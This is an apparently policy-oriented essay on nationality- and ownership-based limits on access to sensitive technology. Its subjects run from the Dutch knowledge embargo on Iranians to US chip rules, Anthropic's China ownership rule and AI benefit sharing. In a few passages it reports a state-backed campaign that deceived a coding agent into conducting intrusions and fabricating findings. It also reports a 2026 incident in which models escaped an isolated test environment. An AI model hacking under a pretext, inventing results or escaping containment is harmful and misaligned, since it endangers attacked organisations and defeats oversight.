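Sander Terphuis, in the opinion piece *Alle Iraniërs worden over één kam geschoren*, complained that the government had lumped all Iranians together, perhaps to save money. Saving money is a common reason for using a proxy, and it isn't always a bad one. Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), argued that nobody can avoid judging people by generalisations. An airline that makes all its pilots retire at 60 loses some who still fly well. If it switches to medical tests, it still predicts each pilot's future from what happened to others with similar results. On this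 view, individual vetting also relies on generalisation, and the methods should be compared on accuracy and cost.

An example with invented figures shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose that a million citizens and a million foreigners want to use a powerful AI system, and that 10 of the citizens and 20 of the foreigners would misuse it. A good check catches 80% of misusers and wrongly stops 1% of harmless people, while a poor one catches 30% and wrongly stops 10%.

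| Measure (all figures invented) | Misusers stopped, of 30 | Misusers who get through | Harmless people excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar all foreigners | 20 | 10 | 999,980 |
| Good check on everyone | 24 | 6 | about 20,000 |
| Good check on foreigners only | 16 | 14 | about 10,000 |
| Bar foreigners and check citizens well | 28 | 2 | about 1,010,000 |
| Poor check on everyone | 9 | 21 | about 200,000 |

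The good check on everyone stops four more misusers than the ban and excludes about 980,000 fewer harmless people, even though foreigners in this example are twice as likely to be dangerous. It still turns away more than 800 harmless users for every misuser, so it needs a quick way to appeal.

Now suppose that each misuser who gets through has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 65% with the ban alone, 47% with the good check alone, and 19% with both. This reduction is the best argument for adding a nationality ban to vetting. The ban would exclude about 990,000 more harmless people, which might be justified if the disaster could kill hundreds of thousands. But a 19% chance of such a disaster is still far too high. A government that believed these numbers should keep the dangerous ability from almost everyone, including its own citizens, and would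 then have little use for a separate rule about foreigners.

The ban looks better when compared with a poor check, which catches only 9 misusers while the ban stops 20. A check has to catch two-thirds of all misusers to match the ban. Intelligence services train people to pass checks, so a government might reasonably doubt that its vetting is good enough. But those services can also get around a ban by recruiting a citizen or borrowing a citizen's account. If half of the dangerous foreigners got around the ban in these ways, it would stop only 10 misusers, one more than the poor check, while excluding five times as many harmless people.

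These totals do not show whether it is fair for one group to bear most of the burden. In *Racial Profiling* (2004), Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser defended some police profiling where race correlates with crime. They argued that much of the hurt people feel when police stop them comes from racism in the wider society, which would remain if profiling ended. Annabelle Lever replied in 2005 that profiling can't be separated so neatly from that racism. Even if Risse and Zeckhauser are right, their argument works best for brief stops. An airport search takes a few minutes, but losing a doctoral place can end a career in physics. Their argument therefore supports extra checks on foreigners better than it supports excluding them. In the example, an agency that can make only a million checks would catch 16 misusers by checking foreigners and 8 by checking citizens.

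Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) gives less weight to the numbers. Hellman argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral worth. In her view, whether it does so depends on its social meaning, not on what officials intended. By this standard many nationality rules demean no one, such as the rule that a Norwegian tourist cannot vote in a Dutch election. But the site ban came close to treating a Dutch professor as a second-class citizen. After he had spent 15 years at the same university, his own state showed that it trusted him less than his colleagues and gave him no way to prove he was trustworthy.

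Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, has also written about the popular idea of a right to be "treated as an individual". He argues that it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. This is a good test for the Dutch rule. Officials could easily have found out how long Kalantar had lived in the country, what he worked on and whether he had ties to Iran's government, but the site ban applied regardless. The teaching ban was less objectionable from the start because an exemption procedure let officials consider such facts, and the 2010 version was better still.

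One response in *Export Control as National Security Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes governments for seeking safety from dual-use technology "not by restricting its harmful use but by restricting its users". This criticism fits closed AI models better than nuclear engineering, because the developers of those models can block a harmful request whoever sends it. A university can't control what its graduates do with their knowledge, so somebody has to decide who may attend the most dangerous courses.

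### What human rights law allows

The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination restricts nationality limits very little, though it seems the most relevant treaty. It prohibits distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, but Article 1(2) exempts distinctions that a state makes between citizens and non-citizens. Article 1(3) also exempts a state's laws on nationality, citizenship and naturalisation, provided they do not discriminate against any particular nationality.

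In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*, decided on 4 February 2021, the International Court of Justice declined to read that last condition as preventing a state from singling out one foreign country. During a political dispute in June 2017, the Emirates had told Qatari residents to leave within 14 days and had barred other Qataris from entering. The court held by 11 votes to 6 that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality, reasoning that people have their origin from birth, while nationality is a legal status that can change. It therefore had no jurisdiction over Qatar's claim. The UN committee that monitors the convention had taken a broader view, under which different treatment by citizenship counts as discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it.

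After this ruling, a rule against Iranian or Chinese citizens does not break the convention just because it names a nationality. It could still break it if officials used nationality as a cover for ethnic origin. In one respect the Dutch ban came closer to a breach than the Emirati one, because it treated some Dutch citizens differently from others, and the exception for distinctions between citizens and non-citizens does not cover that. The court's point that nationality can change also applies poorly to Iranians, because Iran seldom lets them give up their citizenship.

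Other treaties require more of the state. Article 26 of the Covenant, on which the claimants won in 2010, covers discrimination of every kind but permits distinctions that have reasonable and objective grounds. The European Court of Human Rights applied a stricter test in *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996), where Austria had denied a Turkish worker an emergency payment because he was not Austrian. The court held that a state needs "very weighty reasons" to treat people differently solely because of nationality. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is clearly a weighty reason for some restriction, but the state must also explain why the restriction has to depend on nationality, which the Dutch government could not do.

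These treaties mostly protect people on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction, such as an Iranian student in Delft. They probably don't protect an Iranian in Tehran who can't open an account with a foreign AI company. The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that people can't enforce its main provisions directly in American courts. A foreign engineer in San Francisco therefore couldn't simply copy the Dutch lawsuit, even with an equally good moral complaint.

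### Clearance for some or for everyone

In November 2013 the Dutch government replaced the ban with a licence requirement for people of every nationality, including Dutch students. Under the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013), the education minister could refuse permission only if there was an unacceptably high risk that the person's knowledge would help Iran's weapons work. The ministry also shortened its list of sensitive subjects from nine broad fields to six specific topics, all at Delft University of Technology, including a student rocket project.

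Making the majority share a burden gives officials a reason to keep it small, though some people will see this as levelling down, since Dutch students gained a burden and nobody's teaching improved. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in 1949 that the best practical protection against arbitrary government is to make officials apply to everyone the rules they would impose on a minority. The shorter list fits his argument, although the court case had also given the ministry a reason to be careful.

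Britain had chosen a middle course in 2007. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreigners to obtain a certificate from the Foreign Office before postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects. An Iranian can study nuclear physics in Manchester if she obtains one. Citizens of Britain, the European Union, the other countries of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are exempt.

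ATAS uses nationality to decide whom to check, then grants or refuses access based on the result. This is much easier to defend than the Dutch site ban, since a harmless Iranian loses some weeks and privacy instead of her career. The exemptions also save effort, and allied governments can help investigate their own citizens. But a spy with an exempt passport avoids the check. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project, was a naturalised British citizen.

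Any check made before people are admitted can also miss intentions they form later. Khan seems to have offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister only in 1974, after India tested a nuclear device and two years after he started work in Amsterdam. An interview in 1972 might have found nothing even if he had answered honestly, because he may not yet have intended to help. A careful system would therefore also control what people can see after they are admitted and take reports from colleagues like Veerman seriously.

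Dutch practice has since become stricter without returning to a nationality ban. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran led to the suspension of the knowledge embargo, but in 2019 the government began closer checks because of Iran's missile programme. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023) describes a two-stage process. A desk at the education ministry reviews an applicant's questionnaire and documents, and a task force from two ministries investigates any possible risk the desk finds. The checks cover professors, researchers, technical staff and master's students doing research in sensitive fields. They exclude earlier coursework because that material is publicly available.

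After UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, the Dutch government restored the full licence requirement in March 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2026) cites the 2012 judgment as the reason for applying the requirement to all nationalities. Even though it applies to everyone, its list has grown to 14 fields, including advanced computer simulation and related computer science.

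Nationality still matters in these checks. Applicants cover their passport photo, but officials use their personal details to look for personal, academic or professional networks in Iran, and an Iranian student is far more likely than a Dutch one to have parents there. As with the American screen for "substantive contacts", a formally neutral test can mostly affect one group. But while the guards at Petten in 2008 needed to know only that Kalantar was Iranian, an applicant now gets an individual decision and has six weeks to object to it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *How do I apply for an exemption from the knowledge embargo?*

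## US limits on Chinese-owned companies' use of AI

The Dutch government lost in court because it could not explain why its restriction had to depend on nationality. Defenders of American limits on Chinese-owned companies have an easier task. They worry that the Chinese government can give orders to Chinese companies and that an honest engineer inside one could do little about it, so they do not need to claim that a Chinese engineer is more dangerous than a Dutch one.

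### Two rules based on ownership

Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025 because, it said, Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to get around its older location-based limit. It feared that they would build products for China's military and intelligence services, or train rival models on Claude's answers. It also mentioned competition with American and allied technology companies, a commercial motive that deserves less moral weight. But an executive told the Financial Times that the rule had cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", a figure repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

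The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export law did not cover renting out computing power. BIS (2026) presents its rule of 19 November 2026 as a way to stop companies from using rented computing power to get around the controls on chip shipments.

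Under the rule, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 similar chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't split a large job between buildings to stay under the threshold. Centres that already rent out this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to five more countries.

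The headquarters test is older than this rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes an earlier measure that applied the test to direct sales and covered Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries. The embargoed countries include Haiti and the Central African Republic, which are not rivals in AI, so arguments about China cannot justify restricting their companies.

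### The argument for denial

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for denying chips to China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He described DeepSeek's staff as curious researchers who want to make useful technology, but objected that they answer to an authoritarian government. He wrote that the aim was to prevent that government from gaining military dominance, and that people in China should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

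The argument for these limits rests on the Chinese state's power over its companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company that refused could not count on an independent court to protect it. On this view, the government can make a Chinese company use any AI it has for the state, so if powerful AI makes a state better able to spy, sabotage and fight, giving the company access could strengthen the Chinese government in the same ways.

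Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Cyber defenders would also gain time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the months before an open-weight model catches up with the best closed ones as preparation time. Defenders can use the closed models in those months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

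This version of the argument does not require giving priority to compatriots. An AI system that escapes its developers' control, or a cyberattack that spreads, could harm people in Chengdu and Nairobi as easily as in Chicago. A cosmopolitan could therefore support denying Chinese companies access, even though it burdens them, if it lowers a danger that everyone faces.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports only part of this. It compares advanced chips to the materials for nuclear weapons and recommends that governments track them, largely to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. But it also warns against seeking dominance, because a state close to an overwhelming lead in AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging its data centres. On this view, a moderate American lead might gain time, but a very large one could start a conflict.

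### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best public evidence that AI adds to a state's power is a spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state backed the hackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the campaign worked. The hackers built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and tricked the model into believing it was testing a client's defences. The model then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. It did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while humans stepped in at a few decision points.

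The group attacked about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and got into a small number of them. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source software. The model's output included exaggerated and invented findings, so the operators had to check its work. Even so, a few people directed an operation that would once have needed a skilled team.

The campaign is much weaker evidence for an ownership limit. Anthropic already refused users in China, but that did not keep the group out. State hackers can lie about where they are and whom they work for, so they have no reason to open an account in the name of a Chinese-owned subsidiary. Anthropic stopped this group by noticing what it was doing and closing its accounts, which it could have done regardless of who the users were.

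Nobody could have closed these attackers' accounts if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. In that respect, the world was safer with them using Claude than a similarly capable model that no one was monitoring. Supporters of denying access can reply that the models available elsewhere are less capable.

### Does ownership show state control?

Chinese officials reject the claim that their companies work for the intelligence services. Li Keqiang, then premier, said in 2019 that the government did not and would not ask companies to spy on other countries. The intelligence law also requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. But these assurances offer little protection to a foreign customer, who could neither detect a secret order nor challenge it in court. It is reasonable to plan for what a government could order, especially when the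 damage would be hard to undo.

But the size of a Chinese shareholding is only a rough guide to Beijing's power over a company. The Chinese carmaker Geely owns nearly four-fifths of Volvo Cars, which has its headquarters in Gothenburg and is listed in Stockholm, so Anthropic's rule, read literally, shuts out Volvo's Swedish engineers. Beijing could put pressure on Geely, and Geely on Volvo's board, but Swedish law would still bind the managers who received the order, whereas nobody at a company in Hangzhou would be in a position to refuse it.

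The ownership tests also miss some companies that Beijing can influence. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. After the US company Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine the deal under Chinese law. Even after a company moves abroad, its home government can keep some influence over it through the founders' citizenship, their families and technology developed in the home country.

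Ties to the state also vary among companies that are plainly Chinese. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, finds documented state use of and research on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot AI. A licensing office could therefore examine a company's state ties as well as its ownership. This does not refute the argument from compulsion, since the state could later give orders to a company that is independent now.

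American defence procurement offers a less restrictive alternative. A foreign-owned company can do classified work for the Pentagon if it accepts safeguards such as a board with independent American directors and barriers between the parent company and sensitive projects. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems has long worked this way. Officials would probably never let a Chinese-owned company handle weapons designs under such an arrangement. But separate AI accounts, a ban on sharing them with Geely and regular audits might be enough for a Geely-owned Swedish carmaker that wants help with its software.

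The November chip rule comes closer to this model than Anthropic's ban does. A Chinese-owned company can rent computing power below the threshold without a licence, and officials can approve larger amounts. The threshold roughly separates using AI from building large models, so the rule mainly restricts the activity most relevant to the argument about a lead. Anthropic's ban applies equally to a single office user and a laboratory training a rival model.

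### Answering for a government one did not choose

A programmer at a Chinese-owned company may dislike the Chinese government, and in any case could not have voted it out. Avia Pasternak argues in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021) that citizens can owe a share of the costs of their state's wrongs when they willingly take part in the state. She doubts that this applies to many people under authoritarian rule. The case for holding a Swede at Chinese-owned Volvo Cars responsible is even weaker, because he is not a Chinese citizen.

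Defenders can answer that denying access isn't a punishment. A health officer may quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong, because the infection is dangerous whoever carries it. This is a good answer, but a quarantine should be as short and light as safety allows, and should end when the traveller tests negative. Anthropic's rule has no test that a majority-Chinese-owned company could pass without changing its owners.

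An ownership limit often places only a small burden on the companies it excludes. Volvo's engineers can use another company's model, and customers will hardly notice. But when an excluded company can easily find a substitute, the limit also does less for security, because the company has lost little that its government could have used. The limit protects people only to the extent that the denied product is better than the alternatives, and the better it is, the more innocent users lose when they are excluded.

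### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The British government's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the model could attack computer systems and published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

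One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning them into working attacks. In the other, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | About 76% on average |
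| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from the official assessment. Kimi K3 was still the strongest open-weight model the testers had seen. The previous leader, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack.

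These results support the claim that America had a lead in the most dangerous skills. But they overstate the advantage a criminal would get from an American model. The testers measured the American models' full ability by turning off safeguards that paying customers face. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so one success in ten shows a threat to small, poorly protected companies more than to a well-run bank.

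Estimates of the overall gap vary with the test and the date. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 8 months behind in April 2026. UK AISI measured a gap in cyber skills of 4 to 7 months for leading open-weight models in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

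By the autumn many observers thought China had nearly caught up. SCSP reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The state newspaper China Daily put the difference at about 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

The gap has since widened. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that in December the best Chinese model scored 47 on testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The gap in January was 4 points. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complex tasks. But American models also improved faster, gaining 7 points in little more than a month while Chinese models gained 1. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall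 behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

### Does denial preserve the lead?

Denying access seems to work best for chips. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis quoted in Just Security. The Hudson Institute notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that access to advanced chips is their main constraint. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

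Export controls cause only part of the shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese laboratories, especially startups, also have less money to spend. Still, companies that describe chips as their greatest problem would probably be further ahead with unlimited access to them.

Some chips get past the export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them and, until November, largely legal. Restricting sales while permitting rentals excludes weaker buyers but not the best-connected ones, so if the older controls make sense, the new rule does too.

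US policy has not been consistent, however. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It kept the presumption of denial for other exports to companies with parents in arms-embargoed countries, even if the companies themselves are elsewhere. One chip at issue, Nvidia's H200, has more than six times the processing power of the best chip previously approved for China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Officials might hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but they can't also claim that every burden on a Chinese-owned company abroad is necessary for security.

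Refusing access to models is harder to enforce. SCSP reports that Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude at least 44.8 million requests for distillation, but stresses that these are Anthropic's own allegations. Almost 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba sent the largest share, 28.8 million, between 22 April and 5 June 2026, more than seven months after the ownership rule was introduced.

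These figures also show why a company might want to know who its customers are. The Alibaba-linked accounts would have averaged about 26 requests a day each, no more than a busy programmer might send. One account's behaviour would reveal little, so Anthropic would have to connect thousands of them. Identity and payment checks would help, but they would have to cover every customer, because the people running such accounts do not admit to working for Alibaba.

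US law requires officials to consider problems of this kind. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), before controlling an emerging technology, agencies must weigh its development abroad, the control's effect on American development and how well the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware bring marginal benefits at best and that many controls on software would not work. The wider gap of December 2026 suggests that Cremean underestimated the benefits of hardware controls, though the conclusion about software has held up better.

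### Who spends the lead, and on what?

Even a secure lead over China makes AI safer only if American companies use it to slow down. A company can slow down by about as much as it leads its nearest competitor before being overtaken, and that competitor is usually another American company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026, human voters on a public ranking rated Anthropic's best model at 1,503, xAI's at 1,495, Google's at 1,494, OpenAI's at 1,481 and Alibaba's at 1,449. Under the formula used for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58% of the time, but to xAI's only about 51%. If Anthropic had paused for several months, xAI or Google would have passed it well before Alibaba did.

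Amodei responds that democracies can manage competition among their own companies through law and shared standards. That is possible in principle, but the American executive order of June 2026 was voluntary. Without binding rules, American companies may use the months that Chinese companies lose to release models faster. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described the United States and China as racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about them.

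The leading companies have not always been careful, either, and keeping chips from China would not have prevented a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. The company ran several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, but the models got out and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to seal the environment.

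The time has been more useful to cyber defenders, who can start repairing software once they have access to a better model. If 4 to 7 months is the right estimate, many of them will need to hurry. This is a good reason to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but it is also a reason to give early access to hospitals and power companies in many countries, including some Chinese-owned ones.

### Does denial speed up the race?

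Critics argue that denying access pushes China to catch up faster. Liu and Lee (2026) contend in *Strategic Stalemates* that export controls often strengthen Chinese self-reliance and research. One sign of this is that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the absence of American chatbots from the Chinese market also spurred local developers. Older controls on computers and encryption had similar effects.

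China wanted its own chip and AI industries long before the US export controls of 2022. Its government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The controls may have added urgency and given Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, while also depriving Chinese AI developers of the best tools. The second effect seems to have been stronger over the past few months, but the first could be stronger over ten years. A policy that gains the US a year now but creates a fully independent rival later may be worthwhile only if the next few years are unusually dangerous, as Amodei believes they are. Someone who expects slower progress has much less reason to support it.

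Restricting access may also affect what kind of AI China produces. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a Chinese industry that is partly constrained by chip controls and focused on open models and rapid deployment. A company without enough chips to serve its customers has a reason to publish its weights, since other people can then run the model on their own machines. Chinese companies have other motives too, such as winning users abroad. But to the extent that scarcity encourages open release, chip controls help to spread models that no developer can monitor or withdraw, which is a serious drawback for a policy meant to make the world safer.

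### Chinese objections and China's own limits

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains. The equal-rights argument has some force, because the same few American companies and officials decide what counts as responsible use and who qualifies. But a right to develop AI does not include a right to another country's best chips, just as a right to self-defence does not include a right to buy a neighbour's weapons.

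The dispute over distillation is narrower. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft and a security threat. SCSP agrees that the technique is standard but objects to using deception to get around access limits. The Fudan criticism undermines any suggestion that learning from another model's answers is wrong in itself, but it does not excuse the accounts if they were fraudulent.

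China has also complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip controls. The main trade treaty lets a state protect its "essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as when trade supplies a military or during an emergency in international relations. Liu and Lee argue that commercial or dual-use chips and AI models do not meet these conditions. The United States maintains that each country judges its own security interests. Without outside review, countries could justify protectionism on security grounds, but a tribunal that never sees secret intelligence is also a poor judge of military danger.

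China restricts foreign AI as well, mostly by controlling what the public in China can use. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The internet regulator can have foreign services that do not comply blocked. The rules also apply to Chinese providers, and they exempt companies that use AI only internally. China has also adopted an ownership test. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced rare-earth export controls under which it would normally refuse licences to foreign companies on its control lists and to any subsidiary in which they held at least half the shares. The following month, it suspended the measure for a year. According to daily.dev's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*, the government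 is also reportedly planning to make leading AI startups seek approval before taking American money.

China's blocking of foreign chatbots weakens Beijing's complaint about unilateral barriers, but it does not give American companies a reason to exclude Chinese users in return. Chinese censorship mainly harms people in China. A programmer in Shanghai whose government blocks a foreign chatbot has not wronged anyone, and the chatbot's developer would need a separate security reason to refuse access too.

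## Who may claim the benefits of an invention, from obstetric forceps to AI

Someone who is refused an AI model for a good security reason may still have a claim to its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, consider such claims through two much older inventions.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could deliver a baby when a birth went wrong. Until then doctors had relied on often fatal caesarean sections, breaking the mother's pubic bone, or dangerous attempts to end the pregnancy. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business, hiding them under sheets even during deliveries. Forceps entered general use only after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device he had invented independently. In 1813 a visitor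 to the family's old house in Essex found the original forceps under the floor.

Volvo made the opposite choice in 1959. After its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt, the company filed an open patent, which let every other carmaker copy the design without paying royalties. The belt halved the overall rate of injury in car accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. Estimates of the lives it has saved in the United States alone range from 250,000 to 350,000.

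Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh conclude that advanced technologies "belong to the world", meaning that every person is entitled to some material gain from them. They call this the Central Claim, and it covers technologies that could transform many parts of life and create enormous value, as they expect advanced AI to do. People must actually receive the benefit, so a villager with no electricity gains nothing from being allowed to open a chatbot account.

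The claim is narrower than the phrase "belong to the world" suggests. It does not require equal shares, it differs from a right to help govern a technology, and other considerations can outweigh it. The two philosophers support it with five arguments, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of birth, the shared stock of human knowledge and the injustice of the world economy.

### Human rights and the right to science

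The human rights argument starts from basic needs such as food, health, shelter and education. If people have a right to these things, those who lack them have a claim to any technology necessary to provide them. The clearest case is a drug that is the only way to prevent mass deaths in an epidemic. Most people would agree that the need for the drug overrides its owner's wish for exclusive control.

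Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that AI does not yet meet this condition in most of its uses, although they can imagine exceptions, such as forecasting extreme weather. They therefore loosen the condition to cover any technology that is the best feasible way to secure a right. Mobile phones, for example, have helped poor countries with schooling, public health and emergencies while avoiding many of the problems of foreign aid. The duty to provide such a technology falls first on a person's own state. If that state fails, the duty passes to richer states and anyone else able to help, who may include the technology's owners.

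This argument supports a claim to access only until people's basic needs are met. It could strongly support the claim of a clinic in Ethiopia, which Anthropic's list of supported places leaves out. It doesn't support the claims of the Swedish engineers at Volvo Cars whom Anthropic's ownership rule shuts out, or of a Canadian software developer who lost access to Fable 5 for two weeks. Many of the people who complained about nationality limits in 2026 were well-paid professionals, and they need a different argument.

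International law contains a broader right. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone has the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought economic development depended on access to science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) made this right a treaty obligation.

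The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, explained the treaty's requirements in *General comment No. 25* (2020). Benefits include scientific knowledge itself and material products, such as vaccines and fertilisers. The committee rejects a rigid division between scientists who do research and a public entitled only to the results. It notes that the French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Declaration speak of participating in scientific progress, where the English version says "share".

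This reading requires more than the Central Claim does. Suppose a rich country sent Nigeria cheap medicines designed with AI but barred every Nigerian researcher from the models used to design them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could accept the arrangement if the benefit were large enough. On the committee's reading, the researchers would still have a complaint of their own, because the ban would reduce them to customers of other people's science.

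The committee allows limits on the right only if they have a basis in law, promote the general welfare and are proportionate. If several measures would achieve the aim, the state must choose the least restrictive. The June 2026 order would have struggled to meet these conditions, because its legal basis was doubtful and the measures that persuaded officials to lift it did not restrict anyone by nationality.

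In practice, the right gives excluded users little help. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, and the committee's comments are non-binding guidance. A Kenyan who loses access to an American model can cite Article 15 in an argument but has no court where they can enforce it.

### Beneficence and the cost of sharing

Act consequentialists hold that everyone must do whatever produces the best overall outcome. If sharing a technology would relieve great suffering, they think its owners are obliged to share it. Many people find this theory too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rest their argument on a weaker principle: anyone who can achieve something extraordinarily good at "little or minor cost" ought to do it. Peter Singer defended a similar principle in 1972 with the example of a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but will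 get muddy doing it.

Beneficence covers any improvement in people's lives, however well off they already are. A tool that made comfortable people somewhat healthier would count, though less than one that fed the hungry. The difficulty is the cost condition, because building a frontier model costs far more than getting one's clothes muddy. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) estimates that the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million, and cites a forecast that a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027.

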